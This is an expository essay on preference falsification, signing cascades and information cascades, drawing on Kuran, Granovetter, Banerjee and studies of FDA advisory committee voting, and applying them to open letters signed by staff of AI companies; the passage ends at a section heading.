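# Preference falsification and signing cascades in organizations deciding about risk

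## What people think and what they sign

In November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In July 2026, about 4% of the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to a count in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Which letter gives an outsider better evidence of what the staff thought?

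A 97% share of signatures is weaker evidence of opinion than it looks, because managers, colleagues and future employers can see who signed, and people sign for reasons besides agreeing with the text. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied the gap between public acts and private opinion for about half a century, mostly in politics, where their subjects have included revolutions, elections and public scares. The same gap exists inside organizations, and it does most damage when they have to judge a danger, for example in deciding whether to launch a spacecraft or release a product.

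### Preference falsification and its neighbours

Preference falsification means stating a public preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in a 1987 article and built a general theory on it in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A person's private preference is what they would choose or say if nobody could reward or punish them for it. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) equates it with the position the person would take in a secret ballot. The public preference is what the same person says or signs where others can see it. An employee who signs because she wrongly expects her manager to resent a missing name has still falsified her preference, even though the pressure was imagined.

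In the 1989 paper Kuran wrote the choice of a public preference as a sum of two terms:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the private preference and y the public one. R is the reputational gain or loss that comes with y, and N is the satisfaction of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. People pick the y that gives the largest total. Those who would have to misstate their views the most hold out longest, because they would lose the most N. Kuran's example was the supporters of the Shah of Iran who stood by him, despite great danger, even after his fall.

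Kuran left out a term for the value of getting the outcome one wants, reasoning that a single citizen has almost no influence on it. That reasoning seems right for a revolution but weaker for a company of a few hundred people, where the chief scientist's signature may well change what happens and the chief scientist knows it.

People usually need to support a false preference with what Kuran calls knowledge falsification, which means deliberately misrepresenting what they know under perceived social pressure. Suppose an engineer privately wants to postpone a launch but backs it in the meeting. To be convincing, she also has to dismiss the odd test result that worried her. A secret ballot the following week would let her vote to postpone, but her colleagues would still vote without taking the test result into account.

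Several ordinary kinds of behaviour can look like preference falsification. Persuasion changes the private preference itself, so someone who signs a petition because they find its argument convincing would vote the same way in secret. Someone who compromises, signing a weak text because they prefer it to nothing, would also vote the same way in secret, even though they want a stronger one. On the 2026 letter, thezvi remarked that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks, and a signature on those terms can be sincere.

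Politeness is harder to separate from preference falsification. Praising a colleague's dull talk spares the colleague's feelings and doesn't hide a preference about a decision. But if the talk is a proposal and the chair takes the praise for assent, the same words amount to preference falsification. A person who agrees with a letter but doesn't sign it has misstated nothing. This is usually called self-censorship, though anyone who counts the names will still misjudge that person's view.

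How often people falsify their preferences is hard to establish because they are trying to hide it. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes confidential interviews that Northwestern University researchers held with 1,452 students at Northwestern and the University of Michigan. When asked whether they had ever pretended to hold more progressive views than they truly endorsed in order to succeed socially or academically, 88% said yes. Students who had done this only once could answer yes, and the question did not cover pretending to be more conservative. The figure suggests that the experience is common among students, but it does not measure how many signatures on a particular list are insincere.

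### Why one signature follows another

A signing cascade is any run of signatures in which earlier ones make later ones more likely. Four reasons are common. A person who already agrees may wait until so many others have signed that punishment is unlikely. An unsure person may take the earlier names as evidence that the letter is right. Someone else may have held the view for months while wrongly believing that few colleagues shared it, and sign after seeing how many did. And a person may sign, whether or not they agree, because they fear managers and friends will notice that their name is missing.

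Signers sometimes explain why they signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Common knowledge here means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Schulman wanted to correct what people in the field believed about one another.

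Kuran and Sunstein (1999) made a coarser distinction in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. In an informational cascade, people lack reliable information of their own and rely on what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people say what will win approval or avoid censure, whatever they think. They added that the two processes ordinarily interact and even reinforce each other, which is a good reason not to sort signers too neatly. An employee may sign partly because two hundred sensible people have signed and partly because they will notice if she doesn't.

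Still, the value of the finished list as evidence depends on why people signed. When people sign because they feel safer in numbers or discover that more colleagues agree with them than they had thought, they reveal agreement they had been hiding, and the list gets closer to private opinion as it grows. People who are persuaded by earlier signatures sign honestly, but the later signatures add little new evidence because they mostly repeat the earlier signers' judgment. When people sign for fear that their absence will be noticed, each unwilling signature moves the list further from private opinion. An outsider cannot tell from the names alone which of these reasons led people to sign.

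### Why decisions about risk are especially exposed

People misstate their preferences about office furniture too, and not much follows from it. With risk there are three complications.

The evidence starts out scattered among the staff. One engineer has seen a strange reading, and another knows that a supplier changed a part. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) compared two arrangements for people who choose one after another. If each person can see the private evidence of everyone before them, the shared information keeps growing and the group eventually settles on the correct choice. If each can see only what the others did, the accuracy of the shared information is limited, and the group often settles on the wrong choice. This can happen even when every member reasons well and the group as a whole has enough information to choose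 correctly. A list of signatures is much closer to the second arrangement because it records what people did but not what they knew.

Experience is also slow to correct mistakes about risk. People notice a bad printer within a week, but a faulty rocket joint may hold for many flights before it fails, and some of the harms people worry about have never happened. Kuran and Sunstein observed that people often know little about the size of a risk and benefit from following others. They mostly studied cases where they thought people were more alarmed than the danger justified, such as the American scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. A cascade can therefore exaggerate a risk as well as hide one, so a long list of worried signatories needs the same scrutiny as a long list of confident ones.

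Those who decide often gain from going ahead. A delay has a definite cost this quarter, while the benefit of avoiding an accident is uncertain and may never become visible. Staff can see which answer their superiors would like, so arguing for the other one becomes riskier. *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (Loury, 1994) describes an extreme form of this, in which criticism has become impossible and a group can set out on a tragic course that many of its members thought ill-conceived from the beginning.

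AI companies are firms, or divisions of larger firms, that train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Their employees run the tests and watch the models during training, so they learn of problems well before outsiders do. In a June 2024 open letter quoted by The Hill, thirteen current and former employees wrote that as long as governments exercise no effective oversight of the companies, current and former staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were most concerned that AI development could in future accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *Pacing the Frontier* also says that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

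According to the 2024 letter, AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to avoid oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. Employees share these incentives because AI companies commonly pay them partly in equity, so a decision that lowers the company's value also lowers their wealth. The field is also small, and a future employer may read a letter they sign today. The people with the best information about the risk therefore have a personal stake in what they sign, but that stake does not determine which way they sign. Fortune (2026) counted senior executives among the more than 1,200 signatories of the July 2026 letter, and few people have more money at stake in AI development.

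### Reading a result with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the opening question more precise. An outsider starts with some odds that most of the staff agree with a letter. Then the signatures come in. The question to ask is how much likelier this result is if most staff agree than if most do not. The answer is a number, the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

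odds after = odds before × P(result, if most agree) / P(result, if most do not agree)

If the ratio is 1, the odds stay where they were, however many people signed.

Suppose 90 of a company's 100 employees sign a letter, and an outsider began with even odds that most staff agree with it. In the first case, the organizers collect the signatures in sealed envelopes and publish only the total. The outsider might judge that a total of about 90 would turn up in 40 out of 100 companies where most staff agree, and in only 1 out of 100 where most do not. The total is then 40 times as likely if most staff agree, so the odds move from even to 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

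If the names instead went up one by one on a shared page, and everybody expected the manager who stood to benefit from the letter to read it, totals of about 90 would become more common in both kinds of company. They might appear in 60 out of 100 companies where most staff agree and in 30 out of 100 where most do not. The ratio would then be only 2, and the probability that most staff agree would be about 67%. Ninety people signed in both cases, but the evidence is weaker here because under pressure a high total is no longer surprising when most people disagree.

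These percentages are invented, and in practice estimating them is the difficult part. It requires knowing who could see the names, what consequences people would have faced for refusing, and in what order they signed. Interpreting a low total requires the same information, because staff may keep their names off a letter that they would support in a secret ballot.

Whether most employees agree with a letter is also a separate question from whether they are right about the risk. Bayes' rule applies to both, but judging the risk from signatures also requires knowing whether each signer relied on their own information. In the simplest model that Bikhchandani and colleagues use, each person receives one private signal about which of two states is true, and the signal is correct with probability p, which is greater than one half. A signal in favour multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and a signal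 against divides them by the same amount, so opposite signals cancel. If signals are correct two times out of three, each one in favour doubles the odds. Each additional signature justifies another doubling only if it reflects the signer's own signal. If ten people sign and nine of them merely followed the first, all ten may sincerely agree, but an outsider assessing the risk should double the odds only once.

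## How the number of signers changes who will sign

An employee who agrees with a letter may not sign it when only three colleagues have, because her manager could easily punish four people. If three hundred sign, punishing them all would cripple the company, so she may sign even though her opinion hasn't changed. Kuran and the sociologist Mark Granovetter each built a model of groups in which people behave like this. In both models, a tiny change at the start can determine whether almost no one signs or almost everyone does.

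### From payoffs to a threshold

Kuran's 1989 formula added two payoffs, reputation and integrity, and left out the outcome. His 1995 book has three payoffs. *Private Truths, Public Lies*, The New Republic's review of the book, lists them as intrinsic, reputational and expressive utility. For someone deciding whether to sign a letter, intrinsic utility is what the result is worth to her, counted only to the extent that her own signature makes it more likely. Reputational utility is the earlier formula's reputation payoff, and expressive utility is its integrity payoff under a new name.

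The reputational payoff changes with the count. Kuran assumed that members of a camp reward one another with camaraderie, support and a sense of importance, so a camp has more to offer as it grows. Leaving the outcome aside for a moment, a person signs when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of colleagues she expects to sign, and x is how much she agrees with the letter, from 0 (she rejects it entirely) to 1 (she fully agrees). F is what the signers can offer her, f is what the non-signers can offer her, and N, as before, is the satisfaction she gets from being honest.

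An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose each camp's rewards are worth 10 points times its share of the staff, and complete honesty is worth 6 points. When 20% of the staff have signed, someone who fully agrees with the letter gets 2 + 6 = 8 points for signing and 8 + 0 = 8 for staying out. That is her threshold, and she will sign if anyone else does. Someone halfway between the two positions has a threshold of 50%. Someone who thinks the letter is plainly wrong has a threshold of 80%, above which the extra reward for signing outweighs the value he places on honesty. Without the honesty term, all three would switch at 50%, much as in the economist Gordon Tullock's earlier theory of revolution, where people join whichever side offers the greater reward.

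The payoffs above leave out the signer's chance of changing the outcome. Suppose a chief scientist fully agrees with the letter, thinks her name could decide the matter, and values that chance at 5 points. With those points included, she gets 11 for signing alone and 10 for staying out, so she signs first.

A person's threshold for signing depends on what they could lose as well as on how strongly they agree. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it, because they could lose more by being among only a few strikers. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may likewise sign later than a colleague who cares much less about the letter.

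### A hundred people and one gap

Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, on the edge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they will join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, another has 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all hundred are rioting.

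Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter supposed that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although only one person's threshold had changed, from 1 to 2.

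The same arithmetic applies to two companies of a hundred people and a letter:

| Names on the letter so far | People willing to sign, first company | People willing to sign, second company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 51 | 51 |

The list grows as long as more people are willing to sign than have already signed. In the second company it stops at one name, because the only person willing to sign a list with one name is the person already on it. If an organizer persuaded any one of the other ninety-nine to sign early, the list would have two names, and the cascade would continue until all hundred had signed.

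Granovetter's general rule uses the cumulative distribution of thresholds, F(r), which here means the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. (It is a different F from Kuran's.) If a share r(t) has joined by one moment, the share at the next is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process comes to rest where F(r) = r. On a graph with thresholds along the bottom and F up the side, that is the first point where the curve crosses the 45-degree line from above.

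The sudden jump can also occur when thresholds are not spaced evenly from 0 to 99. Granovetter also gave a hundred people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just past that value, it jumped to nearly a hundred. Chance also affects the outcome. If crowds of a hundred form at random from a large city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, 37% of them will have no one willing to start, and another 14% will have only one rioter. Two offices of one company could likewise differ in how many people sign, even if their staff were drawn from the same workforce.

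Friendships can change whether a person joins. Granovetter considered a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people have joined. If the man knows twenty of them, fifteen of whom have joined, and gives friends double weight, he perceives the share who have joined as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins too. When Granovetter and his co-workers added such ties to a simulation of the crowd in which everyone had originally rioted, the most common result under most settings was a single rioter.

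One missing person probably matters less in real life than in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the group's behaviour less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds, and so more predictable. This is probably because a gap at the second signature stops a letter only if nobody signs a little earlier than their threshold implies. Granovetter's warning against inferring individual dispositions from a total still holds, because Macy and Evtushenko also identified conditions in which a cascade succeeds even though the group has little interest in the outcome.

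### Eastern Europe in 1989

A curve can cross the 45-degree line several times, and the group can then settle at more than one level of support. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody publicly supports the opposition as long as people expect less than half the group to support it. If they come to expect more than half, support climbs to 80%. Kuran then made supporting the opposition more rewarding without changing anyone's private preferences. The tipping point fell to 20%, and once expected support passed that point, actual support rose to 100%.

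Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied this reasoning to the communist governments that fell across Eastern Europe in 1989. By hiding their dislike of these governments, East Europeans made them look invincible and led one another to underestimate the chances of a successful uprising. Officials polled the public but guarded the results. The Czechoslovak government's opinion bulletin carried a reminder to researchers that its contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

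In Kuran's account, a turning point came on 7 October 1989, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev visited East Berlin for East Germany's fortieth anniversary. Crowds chanted his nickname and the police held back. Television viewers could see that discontent was broad and the authorities were hesitating. Each demonstration then encouraged a larger one, and the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November.

The Shah's government had also shown restraint before the Iranian revolution, giving the press more freedom and allowing open trials for civilians brought before military courts. Kuran argues that lighter repression lowers thresholds, so a popular concession can bring down the government that makes it. For much the same reason, a chief executive who announces that criticism is now welcome may get far more of it than she expected.

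After such a turn, it looks inevitable. People who had kept their grievances quiet now describe them, so historians can build almost any explanation. People who had been content have a motive to claim they were always opponents. Yet a CIA study had described Iran as an island of stability sixteen months before the monarchy ended, and Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Staff interviews after a successful revolt inside a company deserve the same suspicion, because by then everyone knows which side won.

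The theory can seem to explain any result. Nobody measured people's thresholds beforehand, so one can conclude that they were low enough if a government falls and too high if it survives. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, replied that a theory that forecasts revolutions accurately would refute his prediction of further surprises. But further surprises would be weak evidence for hidden preferences, because they would also occur if people changed their minds quickly or if revolutions depended on luck. Simulations such as those in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020) can check whether Kuran's assumptions produce rare, sudden collapses, but they cannot establish that real people behave as he assumed.

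Measurements of private opinion are a better test. Secret surveys found later in Communist Party archives recorded far more doubt than people voiced in public, as the theory requires. They also recorded a steep fall in faith in communism after 1985, so the events of 1989 partly reflected a real change of mind. Surveys from 1990, used by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, suggest that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, hope of success may have motivated people more than Kuran's 1989 formula allowed, although respondents described that hope after the regime had already given way.

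### Which side carries the penalty

The kind of cascade that brought a hidden majority into the open in the revolutions of 1989 can also create the appearance of a majority that doesn't exist.

The same invented points can be applied to a company where 60 of 100 employees fully agree with a letter and 40 fully reject it. Nobody signs while everyone expects fewer than 20 names. If something persuades the staff that more than 20 will sign, the 60 supporters sign. The 40 opponents would need to see 80 names, so they don't sign, and the final count equals the number of employees who privately agree with the letter.

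In a second company, only 30 people agree with the letter, but the manager wants it signed, and her favour is worth 12 points to anyone who signs. The 30 supporters sign at once. An opponent now gets 3 + 12 = 15 points for signing and 7 + 6 = 13 for refusing, so he signs too, and so do the other 69 opponents, which brings the total to 100 signatures.

Suppose 90 people in a third company agree, but the manager is hostile, so each signer loses 8 points. A supporter's threshold rises from 20% to 60%, and the list can stay empty even though nine in ten would back it in a secret ballot.

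Within about four years, Iranians faced pressure first to support the Shah and then to oppose him. When the Shah founded the Rastakhiz party, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join, and many privately resented having to. As the revolution gathered strength, supporting the government became dangerous because its supporters could expect punishment if the revolution succeeded. Kuran thought this fear helped to bring more and more government workers out on strike. Some of the people marching against the Shah had done very well under him and stood to lose everything under a religious state.

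The penalty can also shift from signing to refusing while a single letter circulates. The first signers may risk their jobs. Later, people who still refuse may risk their standing among colleagues, and the pressure on them grows when signing becomes a display of loyalty. Signatures would come slowly at first and then in a rush, whichever fear people were acting on.

People who openly refuse to sign may be able to stop a false majority from forming. In *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice*, Kamińska, Nowak and colleagues (2026) modelled people who respond to a few randomly chosen neighbours rather than to an overall count. A person hiding her view voices it as soon as one of those neighbours voices the same view. A person already speaking honestly gives way only when all of them publicly disagree with her. These rules are assumptions borrowed from social psychology.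 If they are roughly right, a few well-connected people who openly decline to sign could have influence out of proportion to their number.

### Do larger numbers attract people?

Everything so far assumes that people are more willing to join when they expect more others to join. The best experiment found the reverse. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied university students in Hong Kong before a protest in the city's antiauthoritarian movement. They asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected, with incentives for accuracy. One day before the protest, they gave a random subset truthful information about other students' plans, then asked again about expected turnout. Students who learned that others were more likely to protest than they had thought became less likely to go themselves.

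Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, meaning that one person's action weakens another's reason to act. Shadmehr (2019) pointed out in *Protest Puzzles* that almost all current models of protest predict the opposite. The payoff that Kuran left out in 1989 may explain why the choices can be substitutes. A student who wants a march to succeed may think her presence matters if turnout looks poor, but stay at home if the streets will be full anyway. Her intrinsic payoff from marching then falls as numbers rise, and that fall can outweigh the added safety.

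Signing a letter differs from marching in ways that probably favour Kuran's view that numbers attract more people. Signing takes only a minute, so people have less reason to leave it to others, and the main risk is exposure, which falls as more people sign. But an employee who sees five hundred names on a letter can still reason that hers isn't needed. Some people would then sign only if the list were neither too short nor too long, and a long list would understate support. One experiment with students cannot settle how employees behave, but it does show that larger numbers don't always attract more people.

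Online petitions are closer to staff letters. In *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*, Scott Hale, Helen Margetts and Taha Yasseri (2013) tracked more than 8,000 petitions to the British government. Most of the successful ones grew quickly, and the number of signatures on the first day helped predict the final total. A cascade would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if some causes were more popular from the start and nobody paid attention to the count.

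An experiment can separate those explanations. Margetts and colleagues (2011), in *Social Information and Political Participation on the Internet*, invited people to sign petitions and randomly varied what each person was told about how many others had taken part. This information had the strongest effect when the number exceeded a million, so visible counts can change behaviour by themselves. But members of the public who sign a petition online rarely fear for their jobs, so the effect may have come from learning that others thought the cause worthwhile. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how many names would make an employee feel safe.

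### Signing on condition

If people are waiting for one another to sign, an organizer can let them commit without going first. In an assurance contract, each person's promise takes effect only if enough others make the same promise. For a letter, employees give their names to someone they trust, who publishes them together once an agreed number have committed. If too few commit, the names stay private.

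Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, developed a related idea for sensitive information. An information escrow is an intermediary that holds a person's disclosure and passes it on only under conditions set in advance. In one of their main applications, a victim of sexual harassment could lodge an allegation that the escrow would forward only if others lodged allegations against the same person, so she would not be the only accuser.

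Conditional signing overcomes the gap in Granovetter's second crowd. Suppose the organizers of a letter in the second company promise to publish it only once 50 people have signed. Everyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can then commit safely, because publication guarantees at least 49 other signers. Exactly 50 people have thresholds that low, so the letter comes out with 50 names instead of one, and the remaining 50 people then sign one by one. If the organizers also keep the running total secret, people cannot copy earlier signers, so each commitment is better evidence of the signer's own judgment.

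If the number of names required to release a letter is too low, the signers may still be few enough to punish, while a very high number can attract people who disagree with the letter. In the invented company with 30 supporters and a neutral manager, opponents would sign only if more than 80% of the staff did. A letter released only at 90 names meets that condition, and an opponent who thinks his own name won't decide the matter might commit to avoid being one of the ten left off. A number somewhat above what supporters need to feel safe gives outsiders better evidence of agreement.

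Employees also have to trust whoever holds the names, since a leak would expose the people who had asked for protection. The condition does not remove the temptation to let others take the risk, which may have kept some of the Hong Kong students at home. If a letter falls short and its organizers announce the failure, potential supporters may underestimate their own numbers, because some who agreed will have held back anyway. If the organizers keep quiet, 45 people who committed to a letter that needed 50 may each go on thinking they were nearly alone.

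## How earlier votes and signatures replace private judgment

People sometimes copy one another even when they feel no pressure to hide their views. An employee who is unsure whether a product is safe may see that two sensible colleagues have approved it and reasonably conclude that they know something she doesn't. An information cascade occurs when people set aside their own evidence because they infer from others' actions that those others have better evidence.

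Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and Banerjee, in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), developed the theory independently. In both models, the group can be badly wrong even though each person wants only to choose correctly, reasons without mistakes, and gains nothing by agreeing with the crowd.

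### The third vote

Suppose a company asks its staff, one after another, whether a product is safe. At the start, safe and unsafe are equally likely. Each person has one private signal, which is right two times in three. Everyone hears the earlier votes but not the reasons for them.

The first voter follows her signal. The second can work out her signal from her vote. If his own signal agrees, he votes the same way. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

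If the product is in fact safe, the first two votes come out like this:

| First two votes | How it happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Both signals are right (4/9), or only the first is and the coin favours it (1/9) | 5/9 |
| Both wrong | Both signals are wrong (1/9), or only the first is and the coin favours it (1/9) | 2/9 |
| One of each | The signals differ and the coin favours the second voter's own signal | 2/9 |

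The probabilities are the same if the product is unsafe. Two votes for "safe" are therefore 5/9 likely if it is safe and 2/9 likely if it isn't, which puts the odds of safety at 5 to 2. If the third voter's own signal points to danger, the odds halve to 5 to 4. Safe is still more likely, so she votes "safe", as she would have done with a favourable signal. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her vote and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, even the five-hundredth person.

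When the first two votes differ, they cancel, and the third voter starts afresh as if she were the first. So the chance w of ending in a wrong cascade is the chance that the first pair starts one, plus the chance that the pair splits and a later pair does:

w = 2/9 + (2/9) × w

which gives w = 2/7, or about 29%. For signals of any accuracy p, the formula is (1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²). At an accuracy of 80% the wrong cascade still happens one time in seven.

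Adding voters barely improves accuracy, because a cascade begins after fewer than three votes on average. The chance that ten people vote without starting one is about 1 in 1,800. Even after watching hundreds of colleagues vote, a voter is right 71% of the time, compared with 67% if she had used only her own signal.

When 100 people vote in secret, each on their own signal, and a coin toss settles any tie, they pick the wrong answer about 3 times in 10,000. When the same people decide in the open sequence with the same signals, they settle on the wrong answer about 2,860 times in 10,000. The secret vote is this accurate only because the signals are independent. If all 100 people relied on one faulty test, a secret vote would count the same error 100 times.

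Banerjee's best-known illustration is a choice between two restaurants. People start out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Of 100 people, 99 have signals favouring B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she falls back on the initial odds and goes to A. Everyone else does the same, and the 99 signals favouring B go unused. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. But she makes the best choice for herself and has no reason to consider what others will learn from it. Banerjee called the resulting harm to the people behind her a herd externality.

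### Who should go first

Organizations often let the most expert person speak first, but in this model that can make the group less accurate. If the first voter's signal is right 68% of the time and everyone else's is right two-thirds of the time, the second voter defers to her even when his own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The whole group is then right 68% of the time, compared with 71% if the first voter's signal were no better than the others'.

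Some courts have long had junior judges vote before senior ones, so the juniors cannot copy their seniors' votes. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in this order, and Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in their 2021 survey that US Navy courts use a similar one today. But putting juniors first only delays a cascade unless the later voters know more than all the earlier ones combined.

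Banerjee went further, suggesting that before people know their places in the queue, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the example with 100 people, suppose the first eleven vote in sealed envelopes, and the other 89 see the result before voting in turn. A majority of eleven is wrong about 12% of the time, so the later voters are wrong no more often than that, instead of nearly 29% of the time. The third to eleventh voters each lose the few points of accuracy they would have gained from seeing earlier votes.

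### Fragile agreement

A cascade of a thousand votes rests on as little evidence as a cascade of three, and a little new evidence can end it. In the company where everyone has been voting "safe" at odds of 5 to 2, suppose someone publishes a test result that points to danger and is no more reliable than any one employee's signal. The odds of safety fall to 5 to 4. The next person whose own signal points to danger then reaches odds of 5 to 8 and votes "unsafe", so private evidence begins to affect votes again.

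Agreement that rests on punishment is less likely to give way to new information, because a worrying test result doesn't protect a dissenter from an angry manager. Bikhchandani and colleagues argued in 1992 that conformity held up by sanctions tends to grow sturdier the longer it lasts. An outsider can therefore learn something from how support for a decision responds to bad news. If it collapses after one modest piece of news, the supporters probably hadn't known much. If it survives a damning report, they may be afraid, although they may also have better evidence than the report contains.

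The distinction is hard to draw from history. The 1992 paper gave the spread of anti-communist revolt from Poland as an example of fragile mass behaviour, while Kuran explained the same revolutions by hidden preferences and falling thresholds, and the order of events fits both accounts.

The model's result depends largely on limiting votes to yes or no. If the third voter had to write down a probability, she would put 83% with a favourable signal and 56% with an unfavourable one. She would vote "safe" in either case, but the fourth voter could infer her signal from the probability, so evidence would keep accumulating. Adding only one or two options to the ballot can backfire, however. In an example from the 2021 survey, signals are right 70% of the time, large errors are much worse than small ones, and voters may choose a point halfway between yes and no. The first voter's belief is either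 70% or 30%, which is closer to the halfway point than to certainty, so she picks the middle whatever her signal. Because her choice doesn't reveal her signal, the second voter is in the same position and also picks the middle.

Differences in confidence also help. If a specialist's evidence is right nine times in ten and contradicts a cascade with 5 to 2 odds of being right, she will vote against it, and colleagues who know how good her evidence is will listen. Even misplaced confidence can help. If voters facing a tie always followed their own signals instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 2/7 to 1/5. They would lose nothing, and the next person could learn more from their votes.

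Real people are also less consistent than the people in the model. Srivathsan, Cranefield and Pitt (2021), in *A Bayesian model of information cascades*, simulated voters who chose each answer in proportion to the evidence for it, so they usually but not always picked the likelier one. Cascades still formed when signals were right 80% or 90% of the time. With weaker signals, the group often only leaned one way, and dissenting votes kept appearing.

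### Tests in the laboratory

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the model into a guessing game. Participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the second held the reverse, so a single ball indicated the correct urn two times in three. Each person drew a ball privately, announced a guess to everyone, and earned money if it was right. In most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow, people did follow. Srivathsan and colleagues recount that participants at some stage discarded their own information and went along with the others.

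Angela Hung and Charles Plott repeated the game in 2001 and varied what participants were paid for. Participants relied more on their own draws when they were paid if the majority was right, which makes sense because an honest guess then helps everyone. They conformed more when they were paid for agreeing with the group. A workplace can resemble either version, because people have a reason to report what they know if they care most about the final decision, but a reason to withhold it if their careers depend on fitting in.

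Professionals also copy other people's choices, so inexperience may not be the only reason students do it when guessing about urns. The 2021 survey describes experiments in which traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices against their own signals. It also describes a study in which separate groups downloaded songs and could see what others in their group had downloaded. The groups' popularity rankings had very little in common, as one would expect if early choices influenced downloads more than the songs themselves did.

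These settings leave out the discussion that takes place in most organizations. Participants in the urn game could announce a guess but not explain it, whereas committee members usually talk for hours before they vote.

### The FDA changes its voting rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. For difficult cases, it convenes advisory committees of outside experts. They spend a day questioning the company and the agency's staff, discuss the evidence in public, and then vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve. The votes don't bind the FDA, but it followed 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of those backed by only a majority, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in the journal *Management Science*.

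Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud in turn, usually giving their reasons. In 1999 a committee voted this way on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later. The chairman called first on a Dr. Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

From August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees all voted at the same moment, at first often by a show of hands and later with electronic buttons, and explained their votes afterwards. In *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the agency cited Banerjee's paper and worried that a run of similar votes might sway later voters, "perhaps even subconsciously". It rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public to know what each expert thought. Members therefore still had to answer to patients, companies and reporters for their votes, but they could no longer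 see how their colleagues voted before voting themselves.

Unanimous votes became much rarer. Researchers disagree about why.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in sequence and 29% after the rule changed to simultaneous voting. That fall alone doesn't prove that members had followed one another, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model in which some members vote only on their own assessment and others also learn from the votes already cast. Members voting simultaneously couldn't copy each other, so their votes helped the researchers estimate how good members' private information was and how cautious they were. The researchers then used the exact order of the sequential votes to estimate how many members had followed others.

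Newham and Midjord estimated that about half of the members were willing to herd, but far fewer did, because a member who is willing to follow the others usually agrees with them anyway. They counted a herd vote only where a member would have voted the other way without hearing the earlier votes. About 9% of sequential votes met that test, or a little more than one of the roughly thirteen votes on each question.

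One vote can turn a split committee into a unanimous one. In simulations where members began neutral about a drug, committees were unanimous 25% of the time when voting in turn and 9% when voting at once. Members who followed earlier votes usually reached the right decision, and Newham and Midjord attributed the advantage of simultaneous voting to the rare cases when they didn't. Temporary members were more willing to follow than regular members (55% against 38%), perhaps because they were less sure of themselves on an unfamiliar committee.

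Their model assumes that people follow earlier votes because they learn from them. But the voting record would look the same whether a newcomer voted with the first six speakers because she thought they knew better or because she didn't want to look foolish. The 9% is therefore better read as an estimate of how often earlier votes changed later ones, for whatever reason.

### Did the members copy each other or just talk less?

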